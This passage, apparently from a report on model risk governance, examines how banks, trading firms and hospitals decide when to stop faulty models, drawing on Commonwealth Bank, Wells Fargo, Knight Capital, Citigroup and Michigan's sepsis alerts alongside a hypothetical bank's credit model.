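*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) is the best public account of how this happens. Australia's banking supervisor commissioned the inquiry after a series of scandals at the bank. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel examined the bank's committees in detail, though they looked at operational and compliance risks rather than models. They concluded that the pursuit of consensus had slowed decisions and weakened individual ownership of problems.

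Their clearest case is credit card insurance. The bank noted problems with the product in 2013, and its internal auditors found in 2015 that staff were mis-selling it, but the bank didn't announce that it would withdraw the product until March 2018. Its executive committee met every week, so it must have met more than 100 times between the audit finding and the announcement. But the executives disagreed about the product, and under its charter the committee could only give advice. The formula predicts a wait of a few days for a committee that meets weekly, but it doesn't apply when the committee can't make the decision.

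Laker and colleagues also report that the average time to resolve the auditors' more serious findings rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. The bank had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the serious findings that came from poorly rated audits and were still open in October 2017. That makes a 30% chance of one deferral look plausible, but it isn't direct evidence, because open findings always include a disproportionate number of slow ones, and extending a repair deadline is different from deferring a decision.

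Another Commonwealth Bank committee, on data quality, had not been active since late 2016. The bank says it has since addressed all 35 of the inquiry's recommendations.

Wells Fargo's case is closer to the invented bank's because Wells Fargo used a faulty formula to turn people down. The formula determined whether borrowers who had fallen behind on their mortgages could get easier terms. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) that settled the case with the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the formula overstated lawyers' fees from at least 2011, so some borrowers who qualified for new terms never got an offer. The bank learned of the error in late 2013, decided that it wasn't hurting anyone's chances, and tried to correct it, but found in March 2018 that the correction hadn't worked. About 3,200 accounts had wrong outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and the bank is paying roughly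 $77 million in compensation, or about $24,000 an account.

The CFPB says Wells Fargo knew of the wrongful denials for years before it dealt with them. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order doesn't attribute the problem to a committee. More frequent meetings might have made no difference, since the bank had already considered the matter and reached the wrong answer. The delay came from weak deliberation and a repair that evidently nobody tested properly. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) also found inadequacies in the bank's independent risk management and internal audit of this work, which might have caught the mistake.

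### The case for committees

Committees have advantages. Their members know different things, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published an argument that this makes a group's judgement better than an individual's. If seven members each have a 70% chance of judging a breach correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 87% of the time.

The seven members' judgments are not independent, because they all read the same report, often written by the people who built the model or answer for its results. If the writers blame a downturn and overlook the income field, the whole committee can make the same mistake. The first few members also provide most of the gain in accuracy. Three people who are each right 70% of the time, judging independently, have a correct majority 78% of the time. A small emergency meeting therefore loses less accuracy than one might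 expect, and the full committee can revise its decision later.

Committees also keep records. The American code requires board risk committees to document their decisions on risk. The UAE's central bank, the CBUAE, makes the model oversight committee responsible for ensuring that important decisions about models are "transparent, justified and documented". If the invented bank leaves its model running, a written reason lets auditors test that choice afterwards. Writing it also makes members consider whether they would want to defend it in public. But a bank can write this record within a day of acting, so record-keeping doesn't justify an eight-week wait.

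A committee can also resist the business side without leaving the job to a single junior employee. Most members of a UAE committee must come from outside the business lines. If the business and risk staff can't agree on a choice of model, senior managers must decide, explain why and answer for the result. Commonwealth Bank's executive committee had no such way to settle a disagreement.

A short suspension would limit the loss from a rash stop, which is the most serious argument for waiting until the next meeting. The committee could meet within two days and suspend the model for five days while staff checked 75 refused files. If the model were sound, this would waste $50,000 at the earlier figure of $10,000 a day, compared with $555,000 if the suspension lasted the 55.5 days until the next meeting. If the model were faulty, the bank would stop it about 53 days sooner and save more than $2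 million at the earlier figure of $40,000 a day. With those numbers and a reliable check, the short suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is higher than about 2%.

### Deciding between meetings

The simplest remedy is an emergency meeting. Committees' rules allow for one but differ on who can call it. At Vanquis, any committee member can have a meeting called, and HRBS provides for extra meetings if any member thinks them necessary. The *Credit Risk Committee* charter lets the chair call special meetings. The difference matters if the chair doubts that the problem is urgent. A validator who isn't a committee member may have no right to call a meeting under any of these rules, and would then have to persuade someone who does.

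Notice periods can undo some of the benefit. If the invented bank required a week's notice even for emergency meetings, the total delay would be 37 days instead of 32, with 40 more wrong refusals. Its rules should let members waive the notice, as Vanquis' do, and attend by phone.

In a written vote, the secretary emails a short paper and members reply with their decision. Members don't have to find a time when everyone is free, but they can't question the analyst together or hear each other's doubts. Delaware's company law, which covers many large American companies, normally lets a board committee act without a meeting only if every member consents. If each of seven members independently has an 80% chance of replying in time, there is only a 21% chance that all seven will, even if nobody objects. For a committee of managers, the bank can write its own rule and accept a majority.

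Chair's action, in which the chair takes an urgent decision on the committee's behalf, is faster still. The chair reports the decision to the next meeting, which can confirm or reverse it. The committee's terms must give the chair this power, because the right to call a meeting doesn't include the right to decide without one. The terms should also name a deputy for when the chair is away or runs the business that owns the model. At the invented bank, it would make little sense for the head of consumer lending to decide alone on an urgent matter about the lending model.

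The UAE is unusual in having a rule specifically for urgent problems with models. The Central Bank of the UAE requires a fast route for reporting a model's sudden decline to the committee and the chief risk officer outside the normal schedule. They may then bring the model's next review forward instead of suspending it. Banks therefore can't claim that the problem must wait for the annual review. But the rule sets no deadline for the committee to meet after the report, so a bank could escalate a problem on Monday and still put it on the next quarter's agenda. This matters less if the chief risk officer can suspend the model alone.

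All these procedures depend on somebody deciding that the matter is urgent. If the invented bank used its two-day procedure for only one serious breach in four and left the rest for the quarterly meeting, the average delay would still be 72 days, with 577 wrong refusals. If it used the procedure for every breach, its 365 models would produce about seven false breaches a quarter, so the committee would hold an unnecessary emergency meeting roughly every two weeks, and busy members would stop coming. The bank could limit emergency meetings to breaches that may be hurting people now, for example when a model's automatic refusals rise above 40% of applicants. The secretary would then call a meeting whenever refusals passed that limit, without asking the head of lending whether it was needed.

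## Automatic triggers and named officers with power to stop

Even an emergency meeting takes a day or two, and someone has to decide that the matter is urgent. A bank can avoid both delays by deciding in advance who or what may stop a model without a meeting. It can let software suspend the model when a measure crosses a limit, or let a named officer suspend it without anyone else's approval. It can also let staff order a short stop that lapses unless the committee confirms it. Regulators already require similar powers at firms that trade shares by computer, where a fault can lose millions of dollars a minute. They have also published detailed accounts of two cases in which the safeguards failed.

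### Three ways to grant the power

The invented bank could write any or all of these rules into its policy for the credit model:

| | Automatic trigger | Named officer | Provisional stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Automatic refusals reach 40% of a day's applicants | The officer's judgement, on any evidence | A validator's reasonable suspicion |
| Who hears of it | Owner, control function and engineers, by automatic message | Owner and committee chair, the same day | Owner and every committee member, with a meeting date |
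| How long it lasts | Until a designated person turns the model back on | Until the officer or the committee ends it | Five days, unless the committee confirms it |
| How it usually fails | It stops a sound model or misses the fault | The officer is away, uninformed or afraid to act | The committee does nothing and a faulty model returns |

An automatic trigger works at night and on holidays, and nobody has to risk their career to use it. It also settles in advance who may stop a system and what evidence justifies stopping it, two questions that Perez separates. If the lowest band normally holds 30% of 400 applicants, random variation would push it to 40% and set off the trigger in the table about once in 200 years. A downturn could set it off in any year, though, and the software can't distinguish a downturn from a fault.

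A named officer can weigh evidence that nobody has quantified, such as a loan officer's remark that applicants' incomes look odd. At the invented bank, the obvious choice is the chief risk officer, with a deputy for absences. The policy has to state that the officer can order a stop without anyone's consent, and whether that power covers the whole model or only some products. It should also state that a reasonable stop won't count against the officer if the model turns out to be sound, because an officer who fears blame may wait while applicants remain at risk.

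A provisional stop suits more junior staff, because a mistake wastes five days at most. Its weakness is that the model comes back on if the committee can't agree or can't meet, so doing nothing has the same effect as deciding that the model is sound. The bank could instead keep the model off until the committee acts, but then a sound model might stay off for weeks because two members were on holiday. A reasonable compromise is to let the stop lapse only after someone has checked the refused files. The policy should also forbid a second stop on the same evidence, or a validator could renew it every five days.

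### What trading rules require

In automated trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of buy and sell orders. The EU's rules for it are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the European Commission's *General Organisational Requirements* (2016), which has applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", an emergency means of immediately cancelling some or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to tell which program and which trader sent each order, so that it can cancel one desk's orders and leave the rest.

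The kill function cancels a program's orders, but it can't reverse completed trades or prevent the program from sending more orders. The regulation therefore separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the program itself without disrupting the market. Firms must review and test those arrangements every year, and must have a written policy on using the kill function.

Compliance staff, who check that a firm obeys the law, need at least a general understanding of how the programs work. They must also have direct access to the kill function or be in contact "at all times" with the people who can use it. A compliance officer without direct access has to rely on a trader, who may refuse to use it. The regulation also requires compliance and risk staff to have enough authority to challenge traders, which is different from the authority to stop them. The firm's written policy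 is the natural place to say whether the person contacted must obey the compliance officer.

The regulation also requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds. Firms must periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

The EU requires a trading system to disable itself automatically if a strategy runs more than a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Other EU controls block individual orders that are too large or too far from the market price. A firm may still send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A lender could use the same procedure when a false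 alarm stops its model. The head of consumer lending could ask to restart the model but could not restart it alone.

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that look erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. With limited exceptions, the broker or dealer must keep those controls under its "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

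The American rule focuses on blocking bad orders before they leave the firm, while the EU also requires a way to cancel them afterward. But the American rule also includes a general duty to manage the risks of market access. The SEC has interpreted that duty to include telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, an interpretation it gave in its first major account of what happens when staff have no such instructions.

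### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

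The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of it that counted how many shares had traded, so the function could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest the rest of the function after the move. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the program and described an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, the staff who received them generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

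Knight had also received 212 customer orders before the opening. Once trading began, the old function processed them and kept sending new orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, buying about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and selling about $3.15 billion of others. Exiting these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

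Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the program, so the orders continued. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses grew too large, so Knight knew how to build such a trigger.

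It also had no emergency procedure. Technology staff looked for the cause while the program was still trading. In an attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old function too. The SEC concluded that these employees needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Its order does not indicate that they lacked permission to do so. They seem to have looked for the fault first, as engineers usually do, but with losses of $10 million a minute they should have disconnected the system first.

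An earlier accident could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used leftover test data when the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had far more controls than Knight. On a British bank holiday, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, reconstructed the next few minutes in its *Final Notice* (2024).

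At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings for the trader, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The rest were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and they removed $248 billion of the order. Other controls rejected another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day.

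The program's own limits then suspended 242 of the 284 individual share orders as they ran. The other 42 kept selling. European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes.

The monitoring teams didn't step in. Eight minutes before the order, the usual monitoring desk handed over to another team because of planned leave. The covering team received 284 alerts about oversized orders and passed none of them on. It called trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, without realising that its own firm was selling. A second monitoring team used software that hid nearly all the relevant alerts. This team sent an email at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

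By then the trader had noticed strange figures on another screen at 9:07, found the mistake, and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) added £33.9 million, so the fines exceeded the loss. Both regulators had reduced their fines by 30% because the firm settled early.

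A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another limit suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident.

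The two firms' failures were nearly opposite:

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | 97 unread emails before the market opened | 711 warnings in one pop-up, most of them easy to override |
| Automatic stops | None on the faulty program | Held back about $418 billion of $444 billion |
| People watching | Saw the positions grow, with no limits on screen | Received alerts and didn't pass them on |
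| What was missing | A working link from limit to program, and a rule for disconnecting | A limit on the whole order, and proper cover for absent staff |
| Duration | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |

Citigroup's loss was about a tenth of Knight's, mostly because its automatic controls held back 94% of the order. The selling program also helped by spreading the sales over the day. The monitoring teams contributed nothing. The trader who had made the mistake finally stopped the selling. This complicates the case for reserving the power to stop a system for independent staff, because the trader worked for the business and had the best information and a working cancel button. A bank that gives stop authority to its control function should think hard before taking it away from the business.

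The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, so the accident was not a complete surprise. In May 2018, a monitoring desk dealt with its alerts one after another because its software didn't rank them by size, and the firm lost $2.7 million on one badly handled order. A bank with hundreds of models could have the same problem if its breach reports arrive in a single unsorted queue.

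### What supervisors have found since

Most trading firms now have automatic controls, but it is less clear who is responsible for them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some had not documented who was responsible for those controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. A compliance officer with a poor understanding of the controls could have direct access to a kill function and still not know when to use it.

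FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports a problem much like Citigroup's forgotten 15%. According to its *Market Access Rule*, some firms lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the day. They didn't require approval, record the reasons or make sure temporary increases expired. Some had also set limits that made no sense for their business.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' controls across the bloc in 2024, after Nordic share prices fell suddenly in 2022. The resulting guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), is not binding. ESMA found that most firms have controls but that their quality varies. Under the briefing, a block that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Traders also shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. For soft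 blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader do something more deliberate than click, such as retyping the order. That would probably help, although a trader who confused two fields the first time may repeat the mistake when retyping.

### Which lessons carry over to slower models

The Central Bank of the UAE applies a similar idea to all models, whatever their speed. Section 9.5.5 of its standards requires banks to define the boundaries of each model's use, meaning the limits and conditions at which the model is "immediately" subject to adjustment, extra conservatism, exceptional validation or suspension. Banks must also use specific triggers to spot abnormal outputs. The boundary rule is stricter than the rule for sudden declines in performance, which leaves suspension optional, because banks must decide beforehand what will happen when a model reaches a boundary.

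How strict a boundary is depends on the response a bank attaches to it. A bank could choose exceptional validation for every boundary and leave the model on. The standards also don't require software to act, so "immediately" may mean as soon as somebody reads the report. Extra conservatism means adding a safety margin to the model's estimates, for example by treating every borrower as somewhat riskier. This protects a bank from bad loans, but it would make matters worse at the invented bank, which would refuse even more people who deserve a loan.

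Much of the trading experience applies to lending. Knight's $2 million limit was useless because nobody had connected it to an automatic control, and a 40% limit on refusals would be equally useless if it appeared only in a quarterly report. The invented bank could have its software count automatic refusals each evening and, if they reach 40%, send the next day's lowest-band applications to loan officers. A daily count takes almost no effort, and alerts within five seconds would be pointless for a model that wrongly refuses eight people a day.

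On the day of Citigroup's error, one of the trader's screens couldn't get the price it needed and used −1 instead, so it showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million. Another warning showed only that the order's value could not be found. A bank should treat a missing measure as a breach, because the same broken data feed can damage both the model and the test meant to catch the damage.

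When an organisation buys a model, its named officer may only be able to ask the supplier to stop it. ESMA wants trading firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's program without the supplier's consent or help. An insurer or hospital that buys a model should seek the same right in its contract.

The biggest difference is that a trading fault is much easier to see. An order for $444 billion is obviously wrong, while a wrongly refused loan looks the same as a correctly refused one. At the invented bank, most of the extra refusals come from the downturn. Without it, the broken income field would have raised refusals only from 120 to 128 a day, or 32% of applicants. A trigger at 40% would never have gone off, and the bank would have kept wrongly refusing eight people a day.

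A better trigger would detect the fault itself. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its program with those that had entered it. The bank could likewise compare the income each applicant typed with the income the model received. Software could do this for all 400 applications every day, and even a handful of mismatches would be a strong reason to stop. This check finds only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, so the bank would still want a limit on total refusals to catch other kinds.

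Insurers have a similar problem with claims. Overpayments show up in the accounts, but refusing valid claims improves an insurer's results for a while, and the first sign of trouble may be a rise in appeals months later. An insurer therefore needs a trigger on the share of claims refused as well as on payments, because triggers on payments alone will protect the insurer but not its customers.

Stopping a model is also less disruptive in trading than in lending or claims handling. A trading firm may lose some business if its program stops sending orders for ten minutes, but loan applicants and claimants still need an answer when a model is stopped. A lender's trigger therefore needs a fallback ready to take over and a much lower false alarm rate.

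### The price of false alarms

Suppose a larger bank connects automatic triggers to 200 models and tests each one weekly. If a sound model has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each test, the triggers will stop an average of two sound models a week, or 104 a year. Few managers would tolerate that for long. Most would raise the limits or disconnect the triggers, leaving the bank without an effective automatic stop, as Knight was.

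Stopping a model only after two breaches in a row would reduce false stops. If errors in successive weeks are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Across 200 models, that comes to 0.02 false stops a week, or about one a year. But a real fault would run for another week, which at the hypothetical bank would mean 56 more wrong refusals.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often models really fail. For simplicity, this estimate applies the earlier figures for the credit model to all 200 models. A stop costs $10,000 a day, and stopping a faulty model saves $40,000 a day. If staff need five days to clear a sound model, each false stop costs $50,000. The two-breach rule avoids about 103 false stops a year, which saves $5.15 million, but it adds $280,000 of harm for each real fault. The bank should therefore stop models at the first breach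 only if it expects more than about 18 real faults a year. If staff could clear a sound model in two days, that threshold would fall to about seven.

This assumes that the test always catches a real fault. If a fault is faint and each weekly test has only a 50% chance of catching it, the first breach takes two weeks on average, but two in a row take six. Waiting for the second breach then adds four weeks rather than one, which means 224 more wrong refusals at the invented bank. Faint faults are common in lending, so the two-breach rule often causes more wrong refusals than a one-week delay would suggest.

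The estimate of one false stop a year also depends on successive tests being independent, which they often are not. If each weekly test covers the last four weeks of applications, successive tests share three-quarters of their data, and an unusual week affects the results for a month. If a sound model has a 25% chance of a second false alarm in the week after the first, the bank would stop about 26 sound models a year instead of one. Testing only new applications each week removes this problem, though a niche product may have too few.

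Lasting changes are harder to deal with. Holiday borrowing may alter the mix of applicants for most of December, and a downturn may alter it for a year. The second test will then repeat the first one's misleading result. Two breaches in a row are good evidence that the result wasn't chance, but they don't show that the model is wrong.

Several models can also breach their limits for the same reason. If 60 of the 200 take data from the same credit bureau and the bureau changes a format, all 60 may breach their limits in the same week. The long-run average could still be two a week, but the bank might stop no models for months and then stop 60 in one week, with nobody to do their work. The bank could cap the number of automatic stops at any one time and refer the remaining breaches to the named officer. It should also rank the models beforehand, so that the ones that can harm people fastest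 are stopped first.

A graduated trigger reduces the trade-off between speed and false alarms. The invented bank could send everyone in the lowest band to loan officers at the first breach and suspend the model only after a second breach. At $25 a case, reviewing 200 people a day would cost $5,000, half as much as a full suspension, and the loan officers would catch some of the wrong refusals during the week of waiting. If only 20 of the larger bank's 200 models refuse people automatically, and each is about as busy as this one, false alarms would lead to about ten weeks of this review a year, costing roughly $360,000 in total.

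## Carrying out a stop and deciding when the model may run again

Once someone orders a stop, engineers can disconnect the model in minutes, but the rest of the work takes days or weeks. The hypothetical bank still receives 400 applications a day. It must also deal with unfinished cases, other models that rely on the credit score, and several hundred people it has already rejected because of the fault.

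### The work after the order

The first step is to send new applications to the fallback, before anyone attempts repairs. Knight's staff made the firm's losses worse by changing code while the program was still trading.

The bank then has to deal with the cases in progress. If it posts refusal letters two days after scoring, about 400 refusals are waiting when the model stops, and about 16 of them are wrong. The bank can hold the refusal letters while staff check them. It can release the approvals, because this fault only makes incomes look too low and so can't cause a wrong approval. If a fault made incomes look too high, the bank would need to hold the approvals and could release the refusals, so someone has to work out the direction of the errors before any letters go out.

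Other models may use the credit score to set interest rates or forecast loan losses. When the score stops arriving, they may fail, reuse an old value or treat the blank as a zero. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025), the Canadian regulator OSFI will expect banks to record each model's dependencies in their inventory. Banks that retire a model should also tell everyone involved and watch for downstream effects. A suspension has the same effects but leaves much less time to prepare, so banks need the list of dependencies beforehand.

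Someone must also save the evidence before the repair begins, including the model version, the limits in force, what each applicant typed and what the model received. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients*, a proposed framework for medical data, includes a table of duties in which the hospital suspends access, preserves evidence, investigates and notifies, while the developer patches the model or rolls it back to an earlier version. The invented bank's own staff handle both the evidence and the repair, and an engineer in a hurry could easily overwrite the faulty form before anyone had copied it.

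Loan officers need to hear about the stop within the hour, or they will keep quoting the old waiting times. Applicants in the queue need a new decision date. Applicants the bank has already refused need a different message, which the bank can't send until it has identified them.

With quarterly committee meetings, the faulty model ran for an average of 85.5 days and wrongly refused 684 people, out of about 17,100 refusals. If the bank kept both the incomes applicants typed and the incomes the model received, software can find the mismatches in an afternoon. If it kept only what the model received, staff would have to reopen all 17,100 files and ask the applicants for their incomes again. At $25 per file, that would cost about $430,000. Even a quick review comes too late for applicants who have since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

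### Choosing a fallback

The bank's three possible fallbacks have different weaknesses. The error figures below are invented, and they count wrong refusals beyond those that a healthy version of the current model would make:

| Who or what decides | Applications handled a day | Extra wrong refusals a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, left on | 400 | 8 | The fault continues |
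| Previous model | 400 | 3 | Out of date |
| Simple rules | 400 | 12 | Ignore most of what the bank knows |
| Loan officers | 250 | 2 | A growing queue |

If the bank's only fallback is a set of simple rules, suspending the model would raise wrong refusals from 8 to 12 a day. OSFI expects banks to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. The previous model looks like the best choice if its data are sound, with three wrong refusals a day. If it reads the same broken income field as its replacement, however, it may make the same mistakes, and so may any rule with a minimum income. Loan officers who can see what the applicant typed would avoid the fault.

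Their weakness is limited capacity. The earlier figure of $10,000 a day is based on staff clearing all 400 daily applications with overtime. If they can manage only 250, the queue grows by 150 a day, and 750 people are waiting after five days. Splitting the decisions between the model and the officers works better. This fault can't cause a wrong approval, so the bank could let the model keep approving people and give the officers only the 200 applicants in the lowest band, which they can handle.

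The bank needs a trial to learn any of these figures. It could send 100 randomly chosen applications to the fallback each quarter, for about $2,500, and record how long they took and how often the fallback's decisions differed from the model's. The trial would also show whether the previous model still runs.

### When stopping does the harm

A fraud model shows more clearly why the power to stop a model is of little use without a fallback. Suppose a bank's model blocks 50 fraudulent card payments of $400 each and 150 honest ones every day. A fault then makes it block 300 more honest payments a day. Each wrongly blocked payment costs the bank $20 in phone calls and lost business.

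The faulty model costs the bank $9,000 a day in wrongly blocked payments if it stays on. If an officer turns it off and nothing replaces it, the bank loses $20,000 a day to fraud, which is $11,000 worse. If an older set of rules takes over, catches four-fifths of the fraud and blocks 150 honest payments, the total falls to $7,000 a day. The officer has the authority to stop the model in either case, but has a good reason to do so only if the older rules take over.

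Switching off a model in a hospital may lead to deaths. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment helps. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't. If the alerts caused all of that difference, switching them off could mean up to 33 more deaths for every 1,000 patients who would have had a prompt response. The true figure is probably lower, because staff would notice some of these patients anyway, and those who got a quick response may have differed in other ways.

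### The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital stopped a sepsis model in April 2020, and its staff later published unusually full accounts of the decision. The model came from Epic, which also supplies patient record software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, according to the university's own report, Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. On Michigan's wards, a score of 6 triggered an alert.

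Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid patient, it paused the alerts because nurses said there were far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression matched the numbers. They pooled data from four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

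| Time from first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone, which explains part of the rise in the share. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the daily total would have stayed at 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, the model misclassifying Covid patients, or both.

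Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, causing the model to issue spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues, who also include Singh, are more cautious. They didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first Covid wave needed intensive care or died. Many alerts may therefore have correctly identified patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, and even accurate alerts are disruptive when nurses can't keep up with them.

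The hospital's committee for governing clinical AI, chaired by one of the letter's authors, decided to pause the model. Nurses reported the problem and the committee acted on it, the same division of roles as at the invented bank. But the hospital acted much faster than the bank. On the pooled figures, daily alerts had been above normal for only one or two weeks when the committee paused the model. It had no proof that the model was wrong, and acted because nurses could no longer use the output. Few banks have a limit based on how many alerts staff can handle, although a fraud team that can investigate 100 cases a day has the same problem when its model sends 300.

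None of the three accounts mentions a replacement. Presumably nurses and doctors relied on their own observation, during some of their busiest weeks ever. The loss was probably small, because the model had not been very good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, cites a test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the test used Michigan's own patients from 2018 and 2019, and that in only 7% of those with sepsis did the model catch a case that a clinician had missed. The results came out in 2021, so the committee may not have known them when it acted.

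Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the verdict, saying Michigan's low threshold was bound to produce false alarms and citing a study that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. If Epic was right about the threshold, the hospital could have raised it instead of pausing the alerts, but the model would then have missed more cases. Switching to a simple checklist might not have helped. In a later study described by HealthITAnalytics, the model outperformed three standard scoring rules for sepsis, though its alerts still came too late to be of much use.

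The accounts also differ on what the hospital did. Wong and colleagues write that it "paused" the alerts, while Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model. For a bank, pausing would be a suspension and decommissioning would be a retirement. Neither paper describes conditions for turning the alerts back on.

### Who may switch off a clinical model

Guidance for American hospitals has grown quickly since then, but it is still vague about who may order a stop. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear who in the United States should set the rules for medical AI or validate the models. They discuss guidance from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group whose members include health systems, patient advocacy groups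 and companies. In May, CHAI (2026) followed that guidance with playbooks on eight topics, including outside suppliers and managing AI throughout its use. Hospitals can use the playbooks to prepare for a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that before launch, the team deploying a tool write a plan for pausing or disabling it and for working without it if it goes offline. It also recommends that hospitals name the person accountable for final safety decisions, and name a replacement when that person changes jobs. A separate team should oversee the deployment and, if possible, share no members with the team deploying the tool.

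However, the person with the final say may come from either team or from the senior members of the hospital's AI governance body, so a hospital could follow all of this advice and still give the decision to the head of the department that depends on the tool. Joyce and colleagues also note that clear accountability for individual tools is often missing.

Two other guides are firmer. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, written for academic medical centres, gives a central office the authority to terminate a tool that underperforms after launch. The Digital Medicine Society proposes a named steward for each model, a safety board of senior staff, and a fixed sequence for serious problems: pause, recalibrate, retire. The US banking guidance nearly reverses this order, starting with repairs. Pausing first is better for a tool that may be hurting patients, provided that the substitute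 is ready.

The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) says, "Governance that can't say no isn't governance," and adds that oversight groups must meet often enough to keep up with the technology. An individual doctor or nurse can already ignore an alert about one patient, but that does nothing for patients on other wards.

### Models that a supplier runs

Michigan could turn off its alerts but couldn't rewrite Epic's model, which is the usual position of an organisation that buys a model. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh, who headed Michigan's AI committee, argued for open-source models that hospitals can test for themselves and turn off if they prove useless. Open code would also let a hospital with the staff to do so repair a fault.

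The buyer of a model is still responsible for using it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital authorise each tool and keep its own record of the version in use, even when the supplier provides the updates. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether a sudden change in alerts came from the patients or from an update. Joyce and colleagues want suppliers to announce any version change that may affect safety, and want a member of the hospital's staff to act as technical owner of each bought tool.

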